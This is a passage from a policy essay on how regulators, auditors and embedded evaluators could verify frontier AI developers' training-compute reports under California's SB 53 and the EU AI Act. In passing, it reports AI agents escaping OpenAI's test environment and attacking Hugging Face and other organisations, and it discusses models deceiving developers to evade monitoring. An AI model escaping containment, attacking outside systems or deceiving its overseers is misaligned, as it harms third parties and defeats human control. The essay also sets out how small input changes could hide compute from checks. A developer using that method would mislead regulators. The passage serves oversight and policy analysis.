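At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local takes this to mean the threshold for a reportable incident, which is unrelated to FLOP. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the Institute for Law & AI finds in a commentary that three did not apply to the breach. The law generally requires actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model, or a disaster on the scale of $1 billion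 in damage.

The fourth kind covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt. The deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the breach may meet some of these conditions but doubts that it meets all of them.

The facts could support either side. The models got out of OpenAI's testing environment and OpenAI reportedly didn't notice, but it may have missed this without being deceived. The models were also taking a hacking test at the time. OpenAI could argue that the test was meant to provoke this sort of behaviour, and a regulator could answer that it wasn't designed to provoke an attack on another company.

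McCandlish could still be right about the compute. If OpenAI's models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, they were not frontier models and the fourth category could not apply, however deceptive they were. But he also said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, so his remark is weak evidence about OpenAI's models. Either way, the incident definition would have given OpenAI a good argument for not reporting, and lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ alone would not have changed that.

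Newsom's response focused on the definition of "critical safety incident". The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, asked officials for advice on widening the definition to include cases like the recent ones in which developers lost control of their models. On the same day, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommended that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI also notes that OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities about Hugging Face.

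OpenAI and a group of outside investigators disclosed the details of the intrusion, although California's law did not require a report. When an AI agent attacks a company's servers, the company is harmed and may find traces of the attack in its own systems. A false compute total has no such victim; Hugging Face, for example, would have had no way of knowing if OpenAI had miscounted the operations it used to train the same models.

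### Companies that asked for stricter rules

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, although a developer that only wanted to avoid regulation would have had good reason to defend the higher threshold. Anthropic had supported SB 53 with the 10²⁶ threshold, which McCandlish described as a starting point. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its models would fall between the two thresholds. He considers that a reasonable result.

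OpenAI changed its position too. It had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face disclosure, it asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards. OpenAI said this would "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". It also said its new safeguards had taken a lot of engineering work and delayed its research at great cost.

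Critics see a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, a technology executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that OpenAI may be able to absorb costs that its competitors cannot. A company that has already paid for safeguards may also gain when its rivals have to buy them.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a similar objection to the 10²⁵ threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argues that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations of leading models, so it would cover less capable systems and impose costs that small firms would find harder to bear than well-funded ones would.

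Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened the first part of this argument. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so they exceeded the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten, if at all. A threshold designed only for models that used around 10²⁷ operations would miss them.

Sacks's point about costs is stronger, but it depends on who has to comply. IT之家 describes Anthropic's proposal as applying to large developers. If the law kept California's revenue test, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would be exempt from the heaviest duties however much compute it used. A start-up that adapted someone else's large model would probably not be a frontier developer, because California's definition is based on the compute the company itself has used or intends to use. The cost would be highest as a share of revenue for companies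 just above the revenue limit. Duties costing $2 million a year would take 0.4% of a company's revenue at $500 million, but 0.02% at $10 billion.

The companies' requests are evidence against the idea that developers always prefer less regulation, but they are much weaker evidence that a developer would count its own compute honestly. A company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone, because the rule also restrains its rivals, and still gain by quietly exempting itself. OpenAI's request did not concern how developers count compute. Anthropic's proposal does concern the threshold, but its claim that a lower threshold would affect it more than other developers is based on its own undisclosed totals and a guess about theirs.

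Lowering the threshold would change which developers are tempted to understate their compute. Nesov now estimates that Opus 4 took 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a little below California's threshold, so one or two disputed items could decide which side it falls on. If the threshold were 10²⁵, its developer would have to hide about 86% of the training compute to get below it. Developers with models just above 10²⁵ would be tempted instead, and many of them probably have less money and attract less attention from outside estimators.

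*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November for state-set standards and independent verification throughout training and deployment. If the legislature adopts them, an outside auditor could gain access to the training records. Newsom's September order listed safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments as documents such auditors might verify, but not the compute total that determines whether a developer has to produce them.

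## The European Union's compute threshold and who can question a report

The European Commission can ask a developer for training records without suspecting it of anything, whereas California would need some reason for suspicion first. The Commission has sole power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it does so through its AI Office. Outsiders and developers' own staff can also report doubts to the AI Office, but few of them can see the training logs, and even fewer would gain from a correct figure.

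### A presumption that developers can contest

The Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", mainly models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list these duties, which include evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping it secure.

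A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. It isn't obvious when a developer "knows" this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests the moment when the developer commits its chips to the main training run, shortly before the run starts. It proposes that the developer file its number of chips, expected efficiency and planned training time. The Commission could later compare that forecast with the logs. But a developer that expects to stay below the threshold would not have to file a forecast.

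Developers of models above the threshold can contest the classification. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal blog post, they must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. A developer with a large but weak model therefore has a lawful way to avoid the duties that come with the classification, and less reason to understate its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold by other criteria, so a developer that understates a powerful model's compute might end up with the duties anyway.

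Developers of models below the threshold may also have to document their compute. Erben and colleagues point out that the technical documentation for a general-purpose model must include its training compute, training time and energy use, and that the AI Office can ask to see it. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. If their developers calculate a total just under 10²⁵ FLOP, they also don't have to document how they reached it.

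The EU amended the Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the Parliament has since updated. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, adds that the amendment bans systems that generate child abuse material or explicit content without the subject's consent. Neither article mentions a change to the compute threshold.

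### An honest estimate on both sides of the line

The Commission accepts two ways of estimating training compute. The architecture-based method uses the rule of thumb that Nesov applied to Anthropic's models, multiplying a model's active parameters by its training tokens and by 6. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation (the share of peak speed they actually reach).

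Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 110 billion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens, and later training adds 8 × 10²³ FLOP. All the training together takes 30 days on 10,000 chips. Each chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about that of an Nvidia H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic.

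| Method | What the developer assumes | Total (FLOP) | Against 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Main training run only | 9.24 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Architecture | Main run and later training | 1.004 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| Hardware | 38% utilisation | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Hardware | 40% utilisation | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | Above |

The hardware estimate reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations at a utilisation of 39%. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates, but not the utilisation, could only place the total between 5.1 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵.

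The architecture estimate is also uncertain, because the simple formula leaves out some operations whose number depends on the length of the training texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations with a detailed estimate of 4.06 × 10²⁵. If the formula were too low by the same proportion here, the main run would come to about 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations and the total to 1.07 × 10²⁵.

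A developer could also be surprised in good faith. If it planned for 38% utilisation and got 40%, the model would pass the threshold on the last day of training, and the two weeks for notifying the Commission would start only then.

The Commission allows for this uncertainty. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers must keep a record of their method, and the result must be accurate to within 30%. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* specifies that the 30% applies to the reported estimate. A report of 9.7 × 10²⁴ is acceptable if the true total is between 6.8 × 10²⁴ and 1.26 × 10²⁵. For any report between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

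The margin is meant for honest error. But if a developer reported 9.7 × 10²⁴ and the AI Office found 1.2 × 10²⁵ in its logs, the Office would have to show that the developer had chosen its assumptions to get a low answer. The developer could also dispute the counting rules, because the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice can overrule it.

Those rules leave a lot of room for disagreement about what to count. The count covers computation that directly contributes to changing a model's parameters, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists synthetic data generation and fine-tuning alongside the main run. Erben and colleagues would leave out synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. They compare generating it to collecting a dataset, though they acknowledge that the Act's preamble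 mentions it. They also suggest that techniques below a 20% threshold of practical significance might not need detailed tracking. In the example, later training is about 9% of the main run, so a developer that applied this suggestion could stop counting at 9.24 × 10²⁴ and stay below the Act's threshold.

Counting compute is even harder for combined models. If a developer merges ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP into one larger model, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the compute of the largest of the ten, not the total of 10²⁶. They concede that this could let developers hide compute, but have seen no evidence that anyone has.

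### Why matching figures prove little

Erben and colleagues mainly propose that the AI Office check reported totals by requiring both estimates from every developer and comparing them. If the two differed by more than a factor of ten, or contradicted other information from the developer, the AI Office would have evidence of a breach. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, so a gap smaller than that is little evidence of a breach.

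The comparison would catch a careless developer more easily than a dishonest one. In the example, a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could report 38% utilisation instead of 40%, and 13.5 trillion tokens instead of 14 trillion. Both methods would then give 9.7 × 10²⁴, a closer match than most honest figures produce, and neither false input would be off by more than about 5%. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing estimates can't detect fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both.

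They suggest energy use as a third source. An electricity bill might show whether a company had run 10,000 chips or 20,000, but could hardly distinguish 38% utilisation from 40%. A precise figure could also be wrong by much more than that. Chips typically do twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so a developer that trained at 8-bit but used the 16-bit peak in the formula would report half the true total.

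Another proposal is to investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This might expose a large understatement, such as reporting a tenth of the true figure, but a developer with better algorithms would look just as suspicious. If Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure is correct, anyone relying on public estimates would have suspected under-reporting for some of the year's best models.

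Cloud companies' records don't depend on what the developer reports, but Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the Act lets the AI Office obtain them, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The records would mostly give an upper limit on a customer's training compute, and a determined developer could split its work among several companies. The records are also less independent if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

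A developer might also report nothing, so Erben and colleagues propose that cloud companies identify their largest customers and that regulators keep a map of big computing clusters. Few companies own enough chips to pass the threshold, so the AI Office could list the likely ones. Regulators could use the map to identify who could have trained a large model, but not to tell whether a particular model took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations or 1.03 × 10²⁵.

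### The Commission's powers

The Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, get access to it where necessary, order corrective measures and impose fines. 高 lists these powers as Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act. Evaluations are good evidence of a model's capabilities but very poor evidence of how its developer trained it. With full access, the AI Office could count the parameters, one of the two inputs to the architecture formula, but it would still need the developer to disclose the other, the number of training tokens.

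Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. They also cover misleading answers to an information request, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. The California example used a saving of 2 million a year and a one-in-five chance of discovery. With those figures, a €15 million fine would have an expected cost of €3 million, more than the first year's saving. But €15 million is the maximum, and a one-in-five chance looks too high for an understatement of 5%.

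The Commission earns nothing from a correct count. Its officials would look foolish if a model they had treated as small caused a disaster, so they have a reason to look for dangerous models, but much less reason to dispute a reported compute total over a few per cent.

### Experts, customers and staff

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. Under the Act, the panel can send the Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and it can ask the Commission to request information from a developer. Without such a request, panel members know little more about a model's training than other outside specialists, whose estimates can be off by a factor of four. An alert helps members' professional standing if it is right and hurts it if it is wrong. A cautious expert would therefore raise concerns about a model that was plainly too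 capable for its reported compute, but not about one at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own complaints channel, which, according to 高, they can use if the developer falls short on technical documentation, copyright or cybersecurity. The Act entitles them to documentation of the model's architecture and number of parameters, but not of its training compute, so they are unlikely to notice a false total. They might benefit if the developer had to secure the model better. But a complaint could also raise the model's price or lead the Commission to restrict it, so a company whose product depends on the model would probably rather not complain.

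Anyone else, including a rival, can also complain through a public tool for reporting alleged breaches of the rules that the AI Office enforces. Someone with only a suspicion can at least submit it easily. The AI Office would then have to decide which complaints justified an information request.

Only the developer's staff have already seen the logs. A separate whistleblower tool lets people who work with AI developers report breaches securely and confidentially. The EU's whistleblower rules suit a compute report better than California's. The EU directive that covers whistleblowing under the AI Act protects people who report breaches of EU rules, so someone who reported a deliberately false figure to the authorities could be protected even if the model seemed harmless.

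The engineer still gains nothing from reporting unless the law adds a reward. Confidentiality may also do little to reassure them when only a dozen people can see the utilisation figures. Many of the engineers at the leading companies work in the United States, where the directive's protection against retaliation may be hard to use. South Pole's whistle-blower left the company, and an AI engineer who owns shares in their employer could have far more to lose.

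### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit using these powers had 36 staff.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have checked whether their models were general-purpose or posed systemic risk. He says developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna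 Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients. TIC's en la Web puts the number of recipients at more than thirty.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models soon took up much of the AI Office's attention. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers it was "high time" to get their advanced models under control. He also warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

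In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, and legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a month later the Commission wanted more details, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

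None of these accounts mentions the Commission disputing a developer's compute total. It may have asked about one privately, since a developer has to count its compute to know whether its model passes 10²⁵. But the attacks on outside organisations drew headlines around the world and had victims who could complain, so an AI Office with few staff will naturally deal with those before a company whose total might be 3% too low.

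*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the AI Office's pace of enforcement and its resources. In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote an open letter to EU leaders. They noted that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these, including declarations of compute use. The signatories have no private evidence of false figures, but their reason for wanting correct ones doesn't depend on how many models qualify.

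### A regulator instead of an opposed party

The EU's system for compute reports improves on the carbon market because its regulator, the AI Office, wants accurate numbers. Unlike Verra, the AI Office earns nothing from the figures it accepts, and it can demand records that a sceptical buyer of Kariba's credits could not have obtained.

But the Gujarat Pollution Control Board had no conflict of interest either, and it still neglected its audits. Germany's government, which stood to lose from inflated credits, was strict. Like the Gujarat board, the AI Office loses nothing directly from a false report. However, it deals with a few rich and famous companies and has strong powers to question them, so a scandal would be harder to ignore.

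The regulator may even have a reason to prefer low totals. Every model above the threshold brings notifications, risk assessments and incident reports for a small staff to read. In 2025 Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by various dates up to August 2026, with estimates ranging from 25 to 2,007. They recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶, partly so that the regulator could concentrate on a manageable number. An official who already has many models to review has little to gain by proving that another is above the threshold. The EU also wants its own AI companies to grow, and a European start-up just below the threshold would be an awkward first company to investigate.

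Large understatements are harder to defend than small ones. A developer that trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and reported 9 × 10²⁴ would have to explain why it owned so many chips and why its model was so good. The Commission could also designate the model as posing systemic risk without determining how much compute the developer used. The AI Office is therefore likely to be most useful against large understatements, which matter most for safety. Small errors near the threshold matter less because a model trained with 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 9.7 × 10²⁴, even though the law treats them very differently.

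Near the compute threshold, the developer's engineers can see that a figure is false but have little reason to tell the Commission, which has the power to act but can't see the error. The whistleblower tool slightly relaxes the three-part test's requirement that one party meet all the conditions, because an engineer could tell the AI Office exactly which log to request. But the AI Office still depends on someone coming forward, whereas a private party with an opposing interest would look for the error itself.

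The AI Office could depend less on tips if it used random checks, as in the Gujarat experiment. Each year it could randomly choose a few developers from those reporting between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP and ask for their raw chip logs along with the totals. Developers would still supply their own evidence, but forging a month of consistent records for 10,000 chips would take far more work than changing 40% to 38%, and would involve far more people who might talk.

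## Outside auditors hired by AI companies

Regulators could have outside auditors read chip logs. Six companies have each promised the White House to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI. Carbon developers also hire their own auditors, and auditors hired this way approved Kariba's figures. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside the company. One of these evaluators is a nonprofit that takes no fee, so it has less to fear from an unhappy client.

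### The promise to the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control.

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use.
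2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord gave no dates. The companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

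| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts on time may therefore have no agreed standard to audit against, and the board committee could hold its January meeting before the auditor has found anything.

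The promises are voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, but announced no way to enforce them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the agreement as a start. Its text leaves room for later laws.

### Who chooses the auditor and sets the task

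Under the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", which implies that the company will choose and pay the auditor. Neither the accord nor the new timetable provides for the government to assign auditors or for a common fund to pay them.

An auditor that specialises in AI may depend on its client more than Gujarat's auditors did. A team there could audit up to 15 factories a year, so losing one meant losing about 7% of that work. A specialist whose only client was one of the six signatories would lose all its work and have only five other signatories to approach. A large accounting firm could survive the loss more easily, but it might also sell the same company tax advice or consulting worth more than the audit.

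Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could approve controls it had helped design. It could also agree to leave major risks out of its review, and customers might still take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they begin, explain their methods and submit to independent quality reviews, with accreditation where appropriate.

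Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from such rules, though the gaps are real. But her remedies would still let the AI company choose and pay its auditor. Similar safeguards have failed in carbon markets, where auditors need accreditation, and in Gujarat, where the old system limited how often a firm could audit the same factory.

The auditor's job is also unsettled. In September the companies agreed to have someone assess whether their controls work. By December the wording had changed to "monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models directly. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

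The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers involves publishing them or sending them to a regulator. Independent directors have a stake in avoiding disasters and scandals, but they also answer to shareholders, who gain from a low compute figure as long as nobody discovers it is false. The directors could learn of a miscount, correct future counts and never tell California about the models already on sale.

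AI companies could make the choice of auditor more independent without government help. Since 2002, US law has required the audit committee of a listed company's board to appoint and oversee its financial auditor, so that executives can't dismiss an auditor who displeases them. An AI company could give its new board committee the same power over the safety auditor. The auditor would still depend on the company for work, but the managers whose controls it checks could no longer choose or dismiss it.

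### Compute figures are not on the list

The accord's internal controls cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and whether models behave as intended. Training compute is not listed, and it is undecided whether any of the six auditors will check it. A company could choose to add it to its auditor's contract.

Auditors would be better suited to checking compute than to much of the work the companies have promised. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Adding up chip-hours doesn't have this problem. An auditor with the raw logs could tell whether chips had run at 38% or 40% of their peak speed, which an outside estimator can't.

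The auditor would also need a rule for counting compute that the company hadn't written. If the company hired the auditor to confirm only the pre-training figure, an honest auditor would confirm it, even if later training had pushed the model's total compute above the threshold. Carbon auditors had the same problem when a registry's methodology allowed an inflated baseline.

A newcomer just over the threshold would save more from a low figure than any of the six signatories would, and no newcomer has signed the accord.

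### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

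| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations | The same for METR, unclear for the others |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | They publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to wait |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow cuts | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
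| Ending | No law obliges Anthropic to keep METR | No law obliges OpenAI to keep any of them |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. The OpenAI arrangement involves more organisations, but an agreed scope could keep all four from seeing training logs. METR's staff at Anthropic are probably better placed to see compute records, though their stated job does not include checking the company's totals. Anthropic's December disclosure about its compute came from its own executives.

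Anthropic likened METR's staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their day-to-day access but not their legal position, because a bank is legally required to admit its examiners, while METR is inside Anthropic by invitation. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight, and Anthropic's right to withdraw the invitation is one good reason for doubt.

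### What a nonprofit can lose

METR relies on donations, so an AI company can't punish it by withholding a fee. But METR's work depends on access to models and data that the public can't see, and it has used free computing credits from AI companies. A company that disliked a report could offer less access next time. METR's staff might soften their findings to avoid this, much as a carbon auditor might to keep a client.

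METR's record so far is better than that fear would suggest, because it has publicly contradicted both of its hosts, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 22 October it reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. OpenAI widened its monitoring, and a few weeks later it named METR as one of its four assessors. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had up to October 2025, and found that the company's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

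These reports came out while politicians and journalists were watching AI companies closely, after a series of incidents in which models broke into other organisations' systems. Expelling a well-known critic then would have looked terrible. In a calmer year, a company might find it easier to drop METR quietly, for instance by not renewing an agreement. Working at two companies gives METR some protection, since losing access to one would not end its research.

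Readers of METR's conclusion about the acceleration could not check most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Developers would likely redact their compute totals too, since most consider them secret.

However, applying the law requires much less information than the total. An evaluator could publish one sentence saying that it had read the logs, counted everything the legal definition covers, and found the model above or below the threshold. Competitors would learn little from this, and readers would no longer have to rely on the company's word alone, though they would still have to trust the evaluator.

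Such a statement would also give the evaluator a stronger stake in accuracy. METR's donations and access depend on its reputation, which would suffer if it had vouched for a company's compute figure that turned out to be false. Without a signed statement, METR loses almost nothing from the error.

Goodfire has different interests. It is a for-profit company, and Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, joined its $50 million funding round in April 2025. That investment might make Goodfire more willing to find fault with OpenAI, which would make it something like an opposed party. But Anthropic's stake was small, and Goodfire may also want OpenAI as a customer.

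Self-serving bias may also affect evaluators who work alongside a company's staff, even if they have no money at stake. An evaluator who shares an office with a training team for a year may come to see disputes over compute from the team's point of view.

### Proposals for more independent auditors

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to AI companies. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control. They say no AI company should own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds. They also ask each company to admit several organisations, let them say publicly where they disagree, and be open about the terms.

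These conditions would rule out some of the conflicts that Desai describes, such as an auditor with a large consulting contract, but the company would still pick its evaluator. A flat fee satisfies the ban on payment for findings, yet an evaluator who expects the company to renew its contract only after a favorable report has a financial reason to write one. Disclosing the contract's terms would help, because outsiders could see how easily the company could end it.

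Some company leaders would let a common body choose the auditor. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. A government agency supervises that authority, and nearly every American brokerage that deals with the public must join it and pay its fees.

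An AI version could collect money from all its members and assign the auditors itself, so no company could dismiss a strict one. But if the companies controlled its board, they would share an interest in cheap and lenient audits, even as competitors. Verra is formally independent of carbon developers, but the fees it charges still give it a reason to please them. A body could avoid that incentive by charging every member the same amount regardless of what its auditors found.

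A company can also give the money away in advance. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2019 it committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust, so it couldn't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience on the board to assess what oversight of AI would need. A similar trust could pay for compute audits for several years, although it would eventually need more money. Meta added $150 million to its trust in 2022.

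In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues described how California might put its "trust but verify" approach into practice, with public bodies checking what companies disclose. They conclude that the state needs stronger organisations to evaluate AI developers, better information about serious incidents and a plan for AI that automates AI research. They also say that deciding which companies the law should cover is one of the early choices that will shape the system. That decision depends partly on compute totals.

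Under this approach the state wants the answer, which is better than having an auditor report to the company's board. If California also chose and paid the assessors, they would have little reason to please the developer. The state would then need money for the work and a legal right to see the training records. Its recommendations on independent verification, announced eight days later, still need the legislature's approval.

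The report's list of contributors shows how small the pool of experts is. One writer works at Transluce, which might gain from a larger market for assessments. Another has since joined Anthropic, a third has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI. None of this suggests that anyone wrote dishonestly. But an evaluator who may want a job at a company next year has something to lose by criticizing it, even if the company pays no fee. US law bars an accounting firm from auditing a client for a year if someone from the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule.

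### How the arrangements compare with Gujarat

The experiment in Gujarat changed four things about how auditors worked. The AI arrangements mostly change one of them or none.

| Arrangement | Company can't choose the auditor | Company doesn't control the pay | Second team re-checks the results | Pay rewards accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | No | Not required | No |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Yes | Not required | No |
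| OpenAI's four assessors | No | Yes for METR, unclear for the others | Only if their scopes overlap | No |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | No | Partly | Possible, with several evaluators | Apparently not allowed |
| Industry standards body | Possible | Possible | Undecided | Undecided |
| Verification by California | Possible | Possible | Undecided | Undecided |

The accord's outside auditor re-checks the work of the company's internal team, but nobody checks the auditor's own work. Two of OpenAI's four assessors could check each other's work if they examined the same records. If each assessor covers a separate subject, a compute total is no better checked with four organisations than with one.

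Random checks also need adjusting when there are few companies. At Gujarat's rate of 20%, an AI auditor with a single client and one audit a year would have only a 67% chance of being re-checked within five years. With just six companies, a second team could re-check every total every year.

The accuracy bonus would be harder to transfer. The AI Evaluator Forum bans payments that depend on findings, which would literally rule out the bonus, although the signatories were presumably thinking of rewards for favorable findings. The bonus would also be fair only if both teams counted in the same way, as with carbon baselines.

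Random assignment would matter most if many firms competed to audit AI companies, because the companies could then shop around for a lenient auditor. At present, perhaps only a few organisations can read the logs of a large training run, and some of them already have ties to the companies. If California or a standards body excluded every organisation with a conflict of interest, it might have only one or two left to choose from.

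## Sellers, cloud companies and investors as a check on compute reports

An outside auditor has to ask an AI company for its training records, but chip sellers and cloud companies already keep their own records to bill their customers. Tax authorities have long used second records of this kind, and economists have measured how well they work.

### Why Danish wages are hard to hide

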